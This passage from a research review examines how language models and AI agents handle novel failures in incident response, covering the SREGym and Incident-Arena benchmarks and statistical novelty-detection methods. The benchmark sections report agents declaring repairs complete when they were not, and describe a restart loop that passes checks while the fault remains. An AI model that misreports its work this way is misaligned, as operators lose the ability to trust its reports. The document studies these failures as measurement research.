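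The contestant should therefore stay. Several models gave the famous answer to the original puzzle, which is to switch. The question contains everything needed for the correct answer, so missing information can't explain these errors.

Rewording a problem can affect whether a model solves it, even when the correct answer stays the same. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) tested eight models and found that accuracy rose when researchers picked the most helpful rewording of each problem. However, they picked it after seeing the results, and extra attempts would raise accuracy somewhat even if the wording made no difference.

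### People match patterns too

People make these errors too, so the errors don't show that language models reason in a fundamentally different way. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on short everyday scenarios. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but people and models tend to say that it gets warmer. In versions that replaced the soup with another item, 79% of people answered correctly for coffee but fewer than 1% did for stew.

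In a second group, people who got a question wrong were likely to get it wrong again later, and some even defended their answers, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their mistakes. The researchers also disabled internal components of a small model, Gemma 4 12B. Its answers became much less like people's when they disabled the components most sensitive to particular objects. Disabling those most sensitive to the relations between objects had less effect than disabling components at random.

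On these scenarios, the best models made fewer such mistakes than people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while people averaged 71%. Experts also rely heavily on recognizing patterns in emergencies, often with good results.

But the models tended to make the same mistakes as one another, so a second model is less useful as a check. It can even lower accuracy. When Avena and colleagues added another model's wrong answer and explanation to their counterintuitive problems, average accuracy fell by 34% relative to the original score. Wrong answers that the researchers devised themselves lowered it by only 7% to 11%.

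### Does explicit reasoning help?

Reasoning step by step before answering usually helps. Nearly every model that Avena and colleagues tested did better on the counterintuitive problems when it reasoned this way, although doing so did not clearly protect against wrong suggestions. Warner and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models did better on almost every medical test when allowed to reason more. One of the two exceptions was a test that includes recognizing when the right answer is "none of the above", a skill a response system needs when an incident is new.

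Step-by-step reasoning doesn't remove the problem, since the models in MedEinst used it too. The extra steps can make a wrong answer more convincing if the model uses them to justify its first idea. They are more likely to help if they include a specific check, such as looking for another explanation for the one fact that doesn't fit.

### From trick questions to ordinary cases

Like MemTrapBench, these tests overstate how often a model will go wrong in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues say they wrote their questions to find weaknesses, and acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such questions in practice.

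The overall error rate depends on how common altered cases are. If one case in 100 looks familiar but needs a different answer, and the model misses half of those, it makes this mistake once in 200 cases. If one case in ten is altered, it makes the mistake once in 20. Neither medical test measures how common such cases are. In the Microsoft email archive, about a quarter of incidents had a new category of cause, but that figure doesn't show how many of them looked like earlier incidents. An organization could estimate its own share of altered cases by counting the closed incidents in which responders began with the usual diagnosis and later had to change it.

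## How much worse do AI agents do on new kinds of failure?

In the most direct test so far, three AI agents fully handled 58% to 64% of ordinary software failures, but only 15% to 28% of failures of a new kind. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on live software, so the agents had to find and repair faults instead of answering questions about them. It is uncertain how much of the drop came from novelty, because there were only 13 new problems and they may also have been harder.

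### How the test works

SREGym starts an application on Kubernetes, sends it simulated user traffic and injects a fault. The applications include a social network, a hotel-booking service and a ticket service. An agent can read logs and measurements and run commands that inspect or change the system. Each agent tried each of the 90 problems three times with a limit of 30 minutes.

The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model scores it with nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault began, what it is and which components it involves. A diagnosis needs at least seven yes answers to pass. The scoring model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then repairs the system, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the application is healthy again. End-to-end success means a correct diagnosis and a successful repair in the same run.

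Of the 90 problems, 34 are "ported" from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and most of these have a single fault in an application. Another 43 are "similar", with the same kinds of fault in different applications or components. The other 13, which include failing hardware and overloads that sustain themselves, are "new", with nothing like them in the earlier benchmarks.

Stratus is an agent built for operations work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stratus and Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex ran on GPT-5.4. These are their end-to-end success rates without any added distractions:

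| Agent | Ported | Similar | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |

The agents did only slightly worse, if at all, when a known kind of fault was moved to a different application. The ported problems were already public, so the models may have seen them in training. But the agents did about as well on the similar problems as on the ported ones, so memorized answers probably don't explain the gap.

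### A failing disk

In one of the new problems, a disk sometimes returns errors when programs read files from it. The databases on that machine crash with the message "input/output error" because they can't read their storage files. In nine attempts by the three agents, no diagnosis earned more than two of the nine available points, and none earned points for identifying the fault.

The agents saw the errors but blamed software. Their explanations included a cache that dropped its connections, users who overwhelmed the cache with traffic, and an application that handled the error badly. None of the agents proposed checking the disk, for example by reading the operating system's log or the drive's health report.

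An input/output error is a standard sign of a failing device. The models had almost certainly read about this in training, but they seem not to have considered the hardware at all.

A reminder can sometimes fix that. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents on tracing faults in data, found that they ignored a tracker of known incidents even when one of its tickets named the cause. When the instructions drew attention to the tracker, GPT-5 mini went from never reading it to always reading it, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. An instruction to check hardware might have helped in SREGym too. But someone has to think of each reminder in advance, which is hardest for unexpected failures.

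### An overload that sustains itself

A metastable failure begins with a temporary disturbance and continues after the disturbance ends. In one of SREGym's versions, the hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests per second. When a service calls another and gets no reply within 50 milliseconds, it tries again, up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors then slows the application enough for these calls to time out.

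Suppose each request needs one call and the system can handle 10,000 calls per second. Normal traffic is well within that limit. But once every call times out, each request can produce 31 attempts, or up to 93,000 per second across all requests. Even after the processors recover, the retries alone are enough to keep the system overloaded, so calls keep timing out.

Each of these problems combines a trigger in the application, such as the retry setting, with a limit on processing power or memory that leaves the system vulnerable. The limit produces no error messages, so an agent has to search for it. The agents usually found the trigger but missed the limit. In one run, Codex found the limit but dismissed the trigger as a side effect. No agent explained how the two worked together.

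In another problem, a bad setting made the application's services clean up their memory far too often. One agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and wrongly concluded that someone had added an artificial network delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction. It never inspected the memory setting. It blamed a tool that testers use to simulate slow networks, so it may have matched the symptom to a familiar kind of exercise.

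### Stopping at the first plausible anomaly

The agents also made this kind of mistake on more ordinary faults. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on a different service, while Claude Code blamed the software that records request traces. Neither agent inspected the front end in any of its runs.

Clark and colleagues call the agents greedy because the agents take the first plausible anomaly as the cause and then interpret later evidence as support for it. In another problem, a service crashed because a database had the wrong password. The agents often blamed low memory, even though a basic connection to the database worked and only the application's connection failed, which suggests a login problem. In one run, the agent named the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed memory.

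This approach works well when only one thing is wrong with the system, so a clean test environment overstates how well it works. The researchers therefore repeated every problem with added noise, which consisted of brief, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated service restarting. The share of correct diagnoses over all 90 problems fell by 10 or 11 percentage points for each of the three agents. Real data centers always have some unrelated anomalies. The approach probably does the most damage when a failure is new, because the true cause is then less likely to look suspicious to the agent.

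Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *Beyond Fault Localization*, which collected 5,000 investigations by nine agent designs. They traced wrong diagnoses to evidence the agent left out or misread, and to reasoning the evidence did not support. In one case, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't look at its measurements, then went back and blamed the service that showed the symptom. The mix of errors depended more on the agent's design than on its underlying model. An add-on aimed at these errors raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points on two other benchmarks, so the tendency is at least partly correctable.

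An agent that misreads the evidence can end up investigating the wrong kind of fault. The agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) sometimes mistook a code defect for a memory shortage, a network delay or a bad setting.

### Repairs without a correct diagnosis

An agent can fix a failure even after misdiagnosing it. Across all of SREGym's problems, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. The low end of both ranges comes from Stratus running on a weaker model, Kimi K2.5.

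Claude Code gave a correct diagnosis in 74.5% of its runs on ported problems but only 38.5% of its runs on new ones. Its share of successful repairs barely changed, from 71.6% on ported problems to 74.4% on new ones. In 18 of its 39 runs on new problems, it repaired the system after giving a wrong diagnosis. Stratus and Codex got worse at both diagnosis and repair on new problems.

In some of these repairs, the agent matched a symptom to an action that happened to work. In others, it noticed that the failure had persisted and tried something else. Stratus made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. With noise, the averages were 1.61 and 1.55, possibly because the agent often ran out of time. Repeated attempts are therefore not a reliable sign of a wrong diagnosis.

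These were real repairs, since SREGym checks that the fault itself is gone. But trial and error is much riskier on a company's live systems, and a wrong explanation can mislead the engineers who later try to keep the fault from recurring.

### How much of the gap comes from novelty?

Each agent ran each of the 13 new problems three times, but runs of the same problem tend to end the same way, so the 39 runs provide less evidence than 39 separate problems would. Even if the three runs of a problem always agreed, the standard error would be about 13 points for Stratus and Codex, so chance would be unlikely to explain their drops of 46 and 42 points. Claude Code's drop of 33 points is less certain because its standard error would be about 15 points.

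The runs with noise give another reason to doubt Claude Code's figure. The agent solved 48.7% of the new problems with noise, compared with 28.2% without. Noise shouldn't make a problem easier, so most of that increase was probably luck. With noise, Claude Code's success rate fell only from 52.0% on ported problems to 48.7% on new ones, while Stratus's still fell from 45.1% to 10.3% and Codex's from 51.0% to 17.9%.

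The new problems may also be harder. Some combine two faults, one of which produces no errors, and a full diagnosis has to include both. Nobody tested human engineers on them, so there is no independent check on the problems' difficulty.

These problems are also new only compared with the earlier benchmarks. Engineers have published research on failing disks and metastable failures for years, and the models' training data almost certainly included some of it. The gap could therefore understate the effect of novelty, because the causes were not entirely unknown to the models. It could also overstate the effect, because the problems were harder.

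### Later tests with stronger models

Newer models are better at repairing live systems, but they make related mistakes. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 20 tasks, 3,000 runs in total. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 37%. These figures aren't comparable with SREGym's, because the tasks were different and the rules were stricter. A repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent could change only permitted settings.

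Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault. In 595 runs on these tasks, the agent made only part of the necessary fix. It declared the repair complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. This resembles what happened on the overload problems in SREGym, where agents found half of the cause and stopped.

Letting the models reason for longer made little difference to their success rate. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, which could be due to chance, while the cost of a run more than doubled. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise found that longer investigations were not necessarily better. On a diagnosis test, GPT-5.5 scored about 46% with an average of 31 steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% with an average of 83.

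Agents also declared success too early. In 340 of Fu and colleagues' runs, the agent made every necessary change and broke no rules, but the service had not recovered when the agent said it was finished. Sometimes the fix hadn't taken effect yet, and sometimes damage from the original fault remained. In 310 runs by three older models, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*) found that the agents' poor checking of their own results was the strongest predictor of failure.

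Overlapping faults make the work harder still. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on about 60 faults within an hour, with around six active at any time. This schedule was deliberately much busier than a normal hour of operations. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often found the causes, but they almost never completed a repair in the four to twelve minutes each fault lasted.

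Another study suggests that following fixed steps makes agents worse at less common faults. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that choose what to examine with agents that follow investigation steps written by their designers. In 59 of the 90 cases the root cause was a whole service, and in 20 it was a single running copy of a service. Codex, which chooses what to examine, was 9 points less accurate on the single-copy cases than on the whole-service cases, while two of the agents with fixed steps were 31 to 38 points less accurate. One of those two can't read any logs if the procedure it selects has no step for reading them.

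These studies show that stronger models handle more incidents overall, but none of them separates new kinds of failure from familiar ones, so they don't show whether stronger models have closed the gap that SREGym found.

### Leaving a cause undetermined

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tests whether models leave a case open when the evidence doesn't establish a cause. The test uses official investigations of aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and other failures. The model requests evidence over several turns, then either names a cause and closes the case or leaves it open and identifies the missing evidence.

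Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the cases. But it closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined, and 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. GPT-6 Sol closed about six of the 41.

The researchers also removed the evidence that a sound conclusion depended on. For comparison, they removed the same amount of other evidence from another copy of each case. Gemini closed the cases missing the key evidence only 7 points less often than the comparison cases, so that evidence had little effect on its decision to close.

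Training can improve this. After a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on 545 example investigations, removing the key evidence reduced the share of cases it closed by 26 percentage points, compared with 6 before training. The model left 94% of the undetermined cases open, but it closed too few of the cases that investigators had solved, only 45%. Further training that rewarded correct decisions raised that figure to 81%, and the model still left 85% of the undetermined cases open. However, the further training also made its decisions depend somewhat less on the key evidence.

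An ordinary engine fault may leave too little evidence to identify it, so an undetermined cause isn't necessarily a new one. But with either kind, the agent has to withhold a diagnosis that merely sounds plausible.

### How to test for novelty

A proper test would keep whole families of faults out of the agent's training data and stored cases. If researchers split incidents at random, nine disk failures may end up in the training data and a tenth in the test, which then measures how well the agent handles a kind of failure it has already seen.

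Some tests withhold less than a whole family of failures. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems via Cascaded Conditional Learning with Hypergraphs* (2025) withheld 40% of the faulty components for each type of failure, which tests known faults in new places. Two existing methods got much worse because they couldn't handle alerts they had never seen. *AOI* (2026), a system that learns from failed diagnoses, comes closer to withholding a whole family by dividing the AIOpsLab problems by type of fault.

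Researchers can also divide incidents by time, as *Robust Failure Diagnosis of Microservice System through Multimodal Data* (2023) did by training on earlier failures and testing on later ones. This matches how companies use these systems, and it prevents information about later incidents from leaking into training. But many later incidents are repeats, so researchers need to report results for the first occurrence of each cause separately. For a language model, the test incidents should also be more recent than its training data, so that it wasn't trained on reports of them.

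The hardest part is separating novelty from difficulty. One solution is to train two copies of an agent on different families and test both copies on both families. These hypothetical success rates show how it would work:

| Trained on | Storage failures | Network failures |
|---|---|---|
| Storage failures | 50% | 45% |
| Network failures | 30% | 65% |

Comparing the two copies on the same problems shows that unfamiliarity lowers performance by 20 points, both on storage failures (50 − 30) and on network failures (65 − 45). Network failures are also 15 points easier. Testing only one copy would combine these two effects, giving an apparent drop of 5 points for the first copy (50 − 45) and 35 for the second (65 − 30).

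This design can't remove what a model learned before the experiment, so it measures novelty only relative to the added training. The playbook experiment by Li and colleagues had a similar strength, because it tested an agent without memory on the same uncovered faults. Researchers could go further by inventing a system with its own rules, so that no existing text describes how it fails.

When this kind of comparison isn't possible, researchers can at least estimate how hard each problem is. Bi, Zhang and colleagues calculated the chance that a random guess would be right, which ranged from 0.25% to 16.7% across their cases. *DataTrace* ran simple scripted strategies on every task. The time experienced engineers need would probably be a better measure, but it is expensive to collect.

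The scoring also has to distinguish agents that understand a failure from those that only apply a familiar fix. According to Clark and colleagues, a loop that keeps restarting services can pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, because restarting clears the alert even though the fault remains.

Even a perfect score leaves an agent's failure rate uncertain. An agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of passing 60 independent tests in a row, so a perfect score on 60 tests is still compatible with a failure rate near 5%. A perfect score on 13 tests is compatible with a rate as high as about 21%, and showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Three runs of one problem don't count as three independent tests. If all 60 tests come from a few families of faults, they are weak evidence of how the agent will do on another family.

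### Does more varied training help?

Experience helps agents diagnose faults of the same kind faster. *Exo* (2026), a system that builds its own diagnostic tools, learned from 21 SREGym incidents and was then tested on 20 others from the same families in different applications. Its median diagnosis time fell from 81 seconds to 53, with about the same accuracy.

The evidence on new kinds of failure is weaker. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Training made agents much better at new tasks in the same environment, but it helped less reliably in environments they had not seen.

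Variety in training may matter more than realism. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents improved more on simulated science tasks after training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, than after training on a more realistic household simulation. The training environments that transferred best required agents to process a lot of information and make complicated plans. This suggests that agents could benefit from practicing difficult investigations even if the faults are artificial, although none of these tasks involved incident response.

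Having many scenarios doesn't guarantee much variety. SREGym can combine its faults and components in 3,623 ways, but 3,475 of these come from putting the same 25 faults in 139 places. An agent trained on all of them would still see few kinds of failure.

Bi, Wang and Ma report the best result on a task close to incident response. Training raised a small model's accuracy in deciding whether to close a case from 50%, no better than chance, to 83% on the kinds of investigation it had practiced. On unfamiliar kinds, such as pipeline accidents, medical cases and faults in a chemical plant, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%, about half as large an improvement. The true figures may be slightly lower, because the researchers used some of the test cases to choose the final version of the model. Training also improved the model's restraint and use of evidence, but not its ability to find causes.

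Lessons that agents learn only from failures seem to transfer poorly to new tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents drew lessons from tasks they had failed, including household tasks, customer service and online shopping. The lessons helped when an agent retried the same task but rarely helped on new ones, partly because agents often misunderstood why they had failed. But in four of five comparisons, even agents given only lessons that people had verified did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons.

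Lessons from successful attempts helped much more, probably because they show a whole procedure that works. This is another reason to keep complete records of successful investigations, including the checks that ruled out other causes.

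## Can a system tell that an event is new?

A warning that an incident is new would be useful even if the system couldn't diagnose it. Researchers have built many novelty detectors, which catch most inputs that look very different from past ones but miss many that look similar. No detector can catch a new cause that produces exactly the same evidence as an old one.

A detector scores how familiar an input looks and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. They can do this without examples of novel inputs. The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that pass. Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100%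 is perfect.

### Scores from the classifier's own output

The simplest score is the classifier's highest softmax probability, max p(y|x). It can work if the classifier is less confident about novel inputs than about familiar ones, even if its confidence is far too high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so the AUROC was 90%. The score did much worse when the novel data were similar to the training data. For a model trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% on text from blogs.

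The energy score uses information that softmax discards. If the classifier gives cause *k* a score of fₖ, the energy is

E(x) = −ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K).

The sum in parentheses is the total that softmax divides by. Suppose a classifier scores two causes at 10 and 5 for one incident and at 5 and 0 for another. It is 99.3% confident in the first cause both times, but the negative energy is about 10 for the first incident and 5 for the second, so the second incident looks less familiar.

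*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of confidence lowered the average miss rate from 51% to 33%.

This score relies on familiar inputs having larger totals. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to make those totals larger, but training can't guarantee this because its penalty depends only on the gaps between scores. In a ReLU network, the scores can also grow without limit far from the training data, so a very strange input may get a large total and look familiar.

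### Distance from known cases

Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the final scores. The Mahalanobis distance from an input to class *c* is

d(x, c) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where φ(x) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for that class, and Σ describes how much features vary within classes. With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the standard deviation is 2 and the input is 6 away from the average, the distance is (6/2)², or 9. The detector flags an input whose distance to even the closest class is large.

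The method assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that many image models violate both assumptions. In those models, an input whose features were all small got a small distance whether or not it was familiar, so the detector often accepted even plain black images. Scaling each feature vector to length 1 before computing anything else largely fixed this and lowered the average miss rate across 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9%.

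The nearest-neighbor score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every list of features to length 1 and measure the distance to the *k*th closest training example:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The method does assume that unfamiliar inputs lie farther from the training examples than familiar ones. In the main test on CIFAR-10, it missed 29% of unfamiliar images, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance. But on the 44 larger models that Müller and Hein tested, it missed 48.9% and did worse than even the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance.

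A retrieval system can compute this kind of score with very little extra computation. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the system can treat low similarity to past incidents as a sign of novelty. In the earlier mail example, the new incident had a similarity of 0.997 to a full-disk case. If the archive had held no case of an unreachable authentication service, the incident would have been novel, but its score would still have been that of a very familiar one.

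### Disagreement and likelihood

An ensemble can detect novelty when its members disagree. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training five networks on the same data. A standard measure of their disagreement is

D(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. When two networks are each 99% sure of different causes, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and each network's own prediction has only 0.06, so D is about 0.64. If both networks instead consider the two causes equally likely, D is 0, because they agree that the case is ambiguous. The score assumes that networks with the same training will differ on unfamiliar inputs. If they all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the same wrong answer.

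The most direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, and flag any input with a low likelihood p(x). This approach can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind it was trained on.

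They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes a typical house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical photograph. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the problem is worst when the new data are simpler than the training data.

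A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how this is possible. In 1,000 flips, the single most likely sequence is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin, because nearly every sequence this coin produces has about 600 heads. Likewise, familiar inputs need not have the highest likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether the likelihood was in the usual range for familiar data, neither too low nor too high. This detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where likelihood alone had failed. The same problem could affect incident logs. If part of the logging system fails, the remaining log may be short and repetitive, and a generative model could assign it a very high likelihood.

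### Near and far novelty

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, separates near-OOD inputs, which come from new categories similar to the known ones, from far-OOD inputs, which differ greatly in content or type. The difference between them is usually larger than the difference between detectors. These are the miss rates that Müller and Hein measured for one strong ImageNet model at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

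| Score | NINCO (near) | SSB-hard (near) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 41.4% | 60.1% | 8.7% |
| Energy | 30.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% |
| Nearest neighbor | 40.9% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 30.3% | 53.8% | 1.4% |
| Mahalanobis with scaled features | 22.4% | 46.9% | 1.3% |

Some of the misses aren't real, because most standard test sets accidentally include images from familiar categories. The NINCO test set had such images removed, and the lowest miss rate for any model on it was 18.4%.

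Newer methods have improved near-OOD detection but haven't solved it. *DUO* (2026) takes its scores from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reached an average AUROC of 0.835 on small near-OOD images, compared with 0.794 for the next-best method. Given one novel image and one familiar image, a detector with an AUROC of 0.835 would still rank the novel one as more familiar about one time in six. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) measure how much an input would add to the diversity of the known data, and report better results than existing detectors on several image benchmarks.

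The best detector on a benchmark may not be the best one for a particular service. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the standard benchmark, compares nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, but *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that several established methods do well only on particular datasets. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that rankings of zero-shot detectors, which use a pretrained model without further training, also fail to transfer. An organization would have to test detectors on its own incidents, for example by withholding all past incidents with one cause from a detector and checking whether it flags them as new.

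### What a conformal p-value guarantees

An energy of −7.11 tells an engineer little by itself. A conformal p-value puts any novelty score on a scale with a known false-alarm rate. The engineer sets aside *n* past incidents that played no part in building the score, then computes

p = (1 + number of past scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1).

With 99 past incidents and none as extreme as the new one, p is 1/100, or 0.01. If four were at least as extreme, p would be 0.05.

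The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 incidents is equally likely. The new incident's score is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most extreme. A system that flags every incident with a p-value of 0.05 or less will therefore flag at most 5% of familiar incidents on average. This limit holds for any score and any model, including a bad one.

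The p-value does not guarantee the system will catch new incidents. Random scores would produce valid p-values but flag only about 5% of new incidents. A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean an incident has a 99% chance of being new, because that chance depends on how common new incidents are.

The 5% is also only an average over the archives an organization might have had. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an unlucky archive can give one user too many false alarms indefinitely. With 99 past incidents and a threshold of 0.05, about one organization in ten would have an actual false-alarm rate above 8%. The paper offers stricter p-values that keep the false-alarm rate within the threshold for a chosen share of archives, such as 90%, but these can catch fewer novel cases.

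Exchangeability is a strong assumption for incidents, which arrive in order from systems that engineers keep changing. After a software update rewords many log messages, familiar faults may all get small p-values. A small p-value is therefore evidence that something differs from the past, but not necessarily the cause. *ConfHit* (2026) points to versions that allow for covariate shift, but these require an estimate of how the inputs have changed.

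### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that five of every 1,000 incidents are novel and that a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That detection performance is about as good as the best results on NINCO.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Familiar | 50 | 945 | 995 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

Only about 7% of the flagged incidents are novel. The detector is still useful, because a person who reviews the 54 flagged incidents instead of all 1,000 will find four of the five novel ones. But that person will also investigate about 12 false alarms for each novel one, which takes time and may lead staff to ignore the warnings.

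For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% with no loss in detection. A stricter threshold would normally miss more novel incidents. It would also need more data, because a conformal p-value can only be as low as 0.004 with at least 249 past incidents.

The result depends heavily on how common novel incidents are. If a quarter of incidents are novel, as in the Microsoft email archive, the same detector flags 200 novel incidents and about 38 familiar ones, so 84% of its alarms are correct. New categories of cause may be common, but failures unlike anything in the industry are rare, so an organization has to decide what counts as new before it can tell whether a detector is good enough. AUROC doesn't reflect how common novel incidents are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other.

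### Shifts that no single case reveals

A change can be obvious across a group of incidents even when each one looks ordinary. If about 10 of the 100 alerts in a week are usually for stuck mail, that number will typically vary by about 3. A week with 25 is very unlikely to happen by chance.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested ways to detect changes in data by comparing a batch of new images with a reference set. The best method ran both sets through an ordinary classifier and compared the distributions of its output probabilities. For each class, it used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It required stronger evidence than usual because it ran several tests at once.

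The share of changes it detected depended on the size of the batch and on how many of the images had changed:

| Share of images changed | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

These averages include some very slight changes, such as faint noise. Even so, the Microsoft email service would need about eight weeks to collect 100 incidents. These tests work better on raw alerts or log lines, which arrive much faster.

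The test can't identify which cases are new, and many of the changes it detects are harmless. For example, it found a difference between the official training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. To check whether a change matters, Rabanser and colleagues used a second classifier to pick out the most unusual cases, then measured the original model's accuracy on them, which requires someone to supply the right answers. Methods that estimate the loss of accuracy without those answers are less dependable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them on 29 datasets and found that they worked for some changes, such as artificial distortions, but not for all real ones.

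Rabanser and colleagues left continuous monitoring as an open problem. An engineer who runs a 5% test every day has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence. One version starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) after each incident, where p is the incident's p-value. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1. The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%.

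If seven incidents in a row each have a p-value of 0.1, none would set off an alarm at the 0.05 level on its own. But each multiplies the total by 1.58, so after the seventh the total is 24.7, which is past the limit.

This guarantee requires p-values that are independent when nothing has changed. Comparing every incident with the same fixed archive breaks that condition, because an unusual archive can make all the new incidents look unusual at once. Bates and colleagues show that when a standard method pools these p-values, and there are three times as many new cases as archived ones, a test designed for 5% false alarms produces 20.5%. For a stream of incidents, the usual solution is to compare each incident with all earlier ones, break ties at random, and then add it to the archive.

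### What no detector can learn

A better score would not fix all of these failures. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 proof that novelty detection is not learnable in general. They call it learnable if some method, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector, whatever the novel data turn out to be.

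The main obstacle is overlap, meaning that familiar and novel events can produce the same input. Suppose a full disk and an exploit the system has never seen both make processes crash and leave identical evidence. The best rule is to call all these incidents familiar if the exploit causes one in ten of them, and novel if it causes nine in ten. The training data contain only full disks in either case, so the system can't use them to determine which rule is right.

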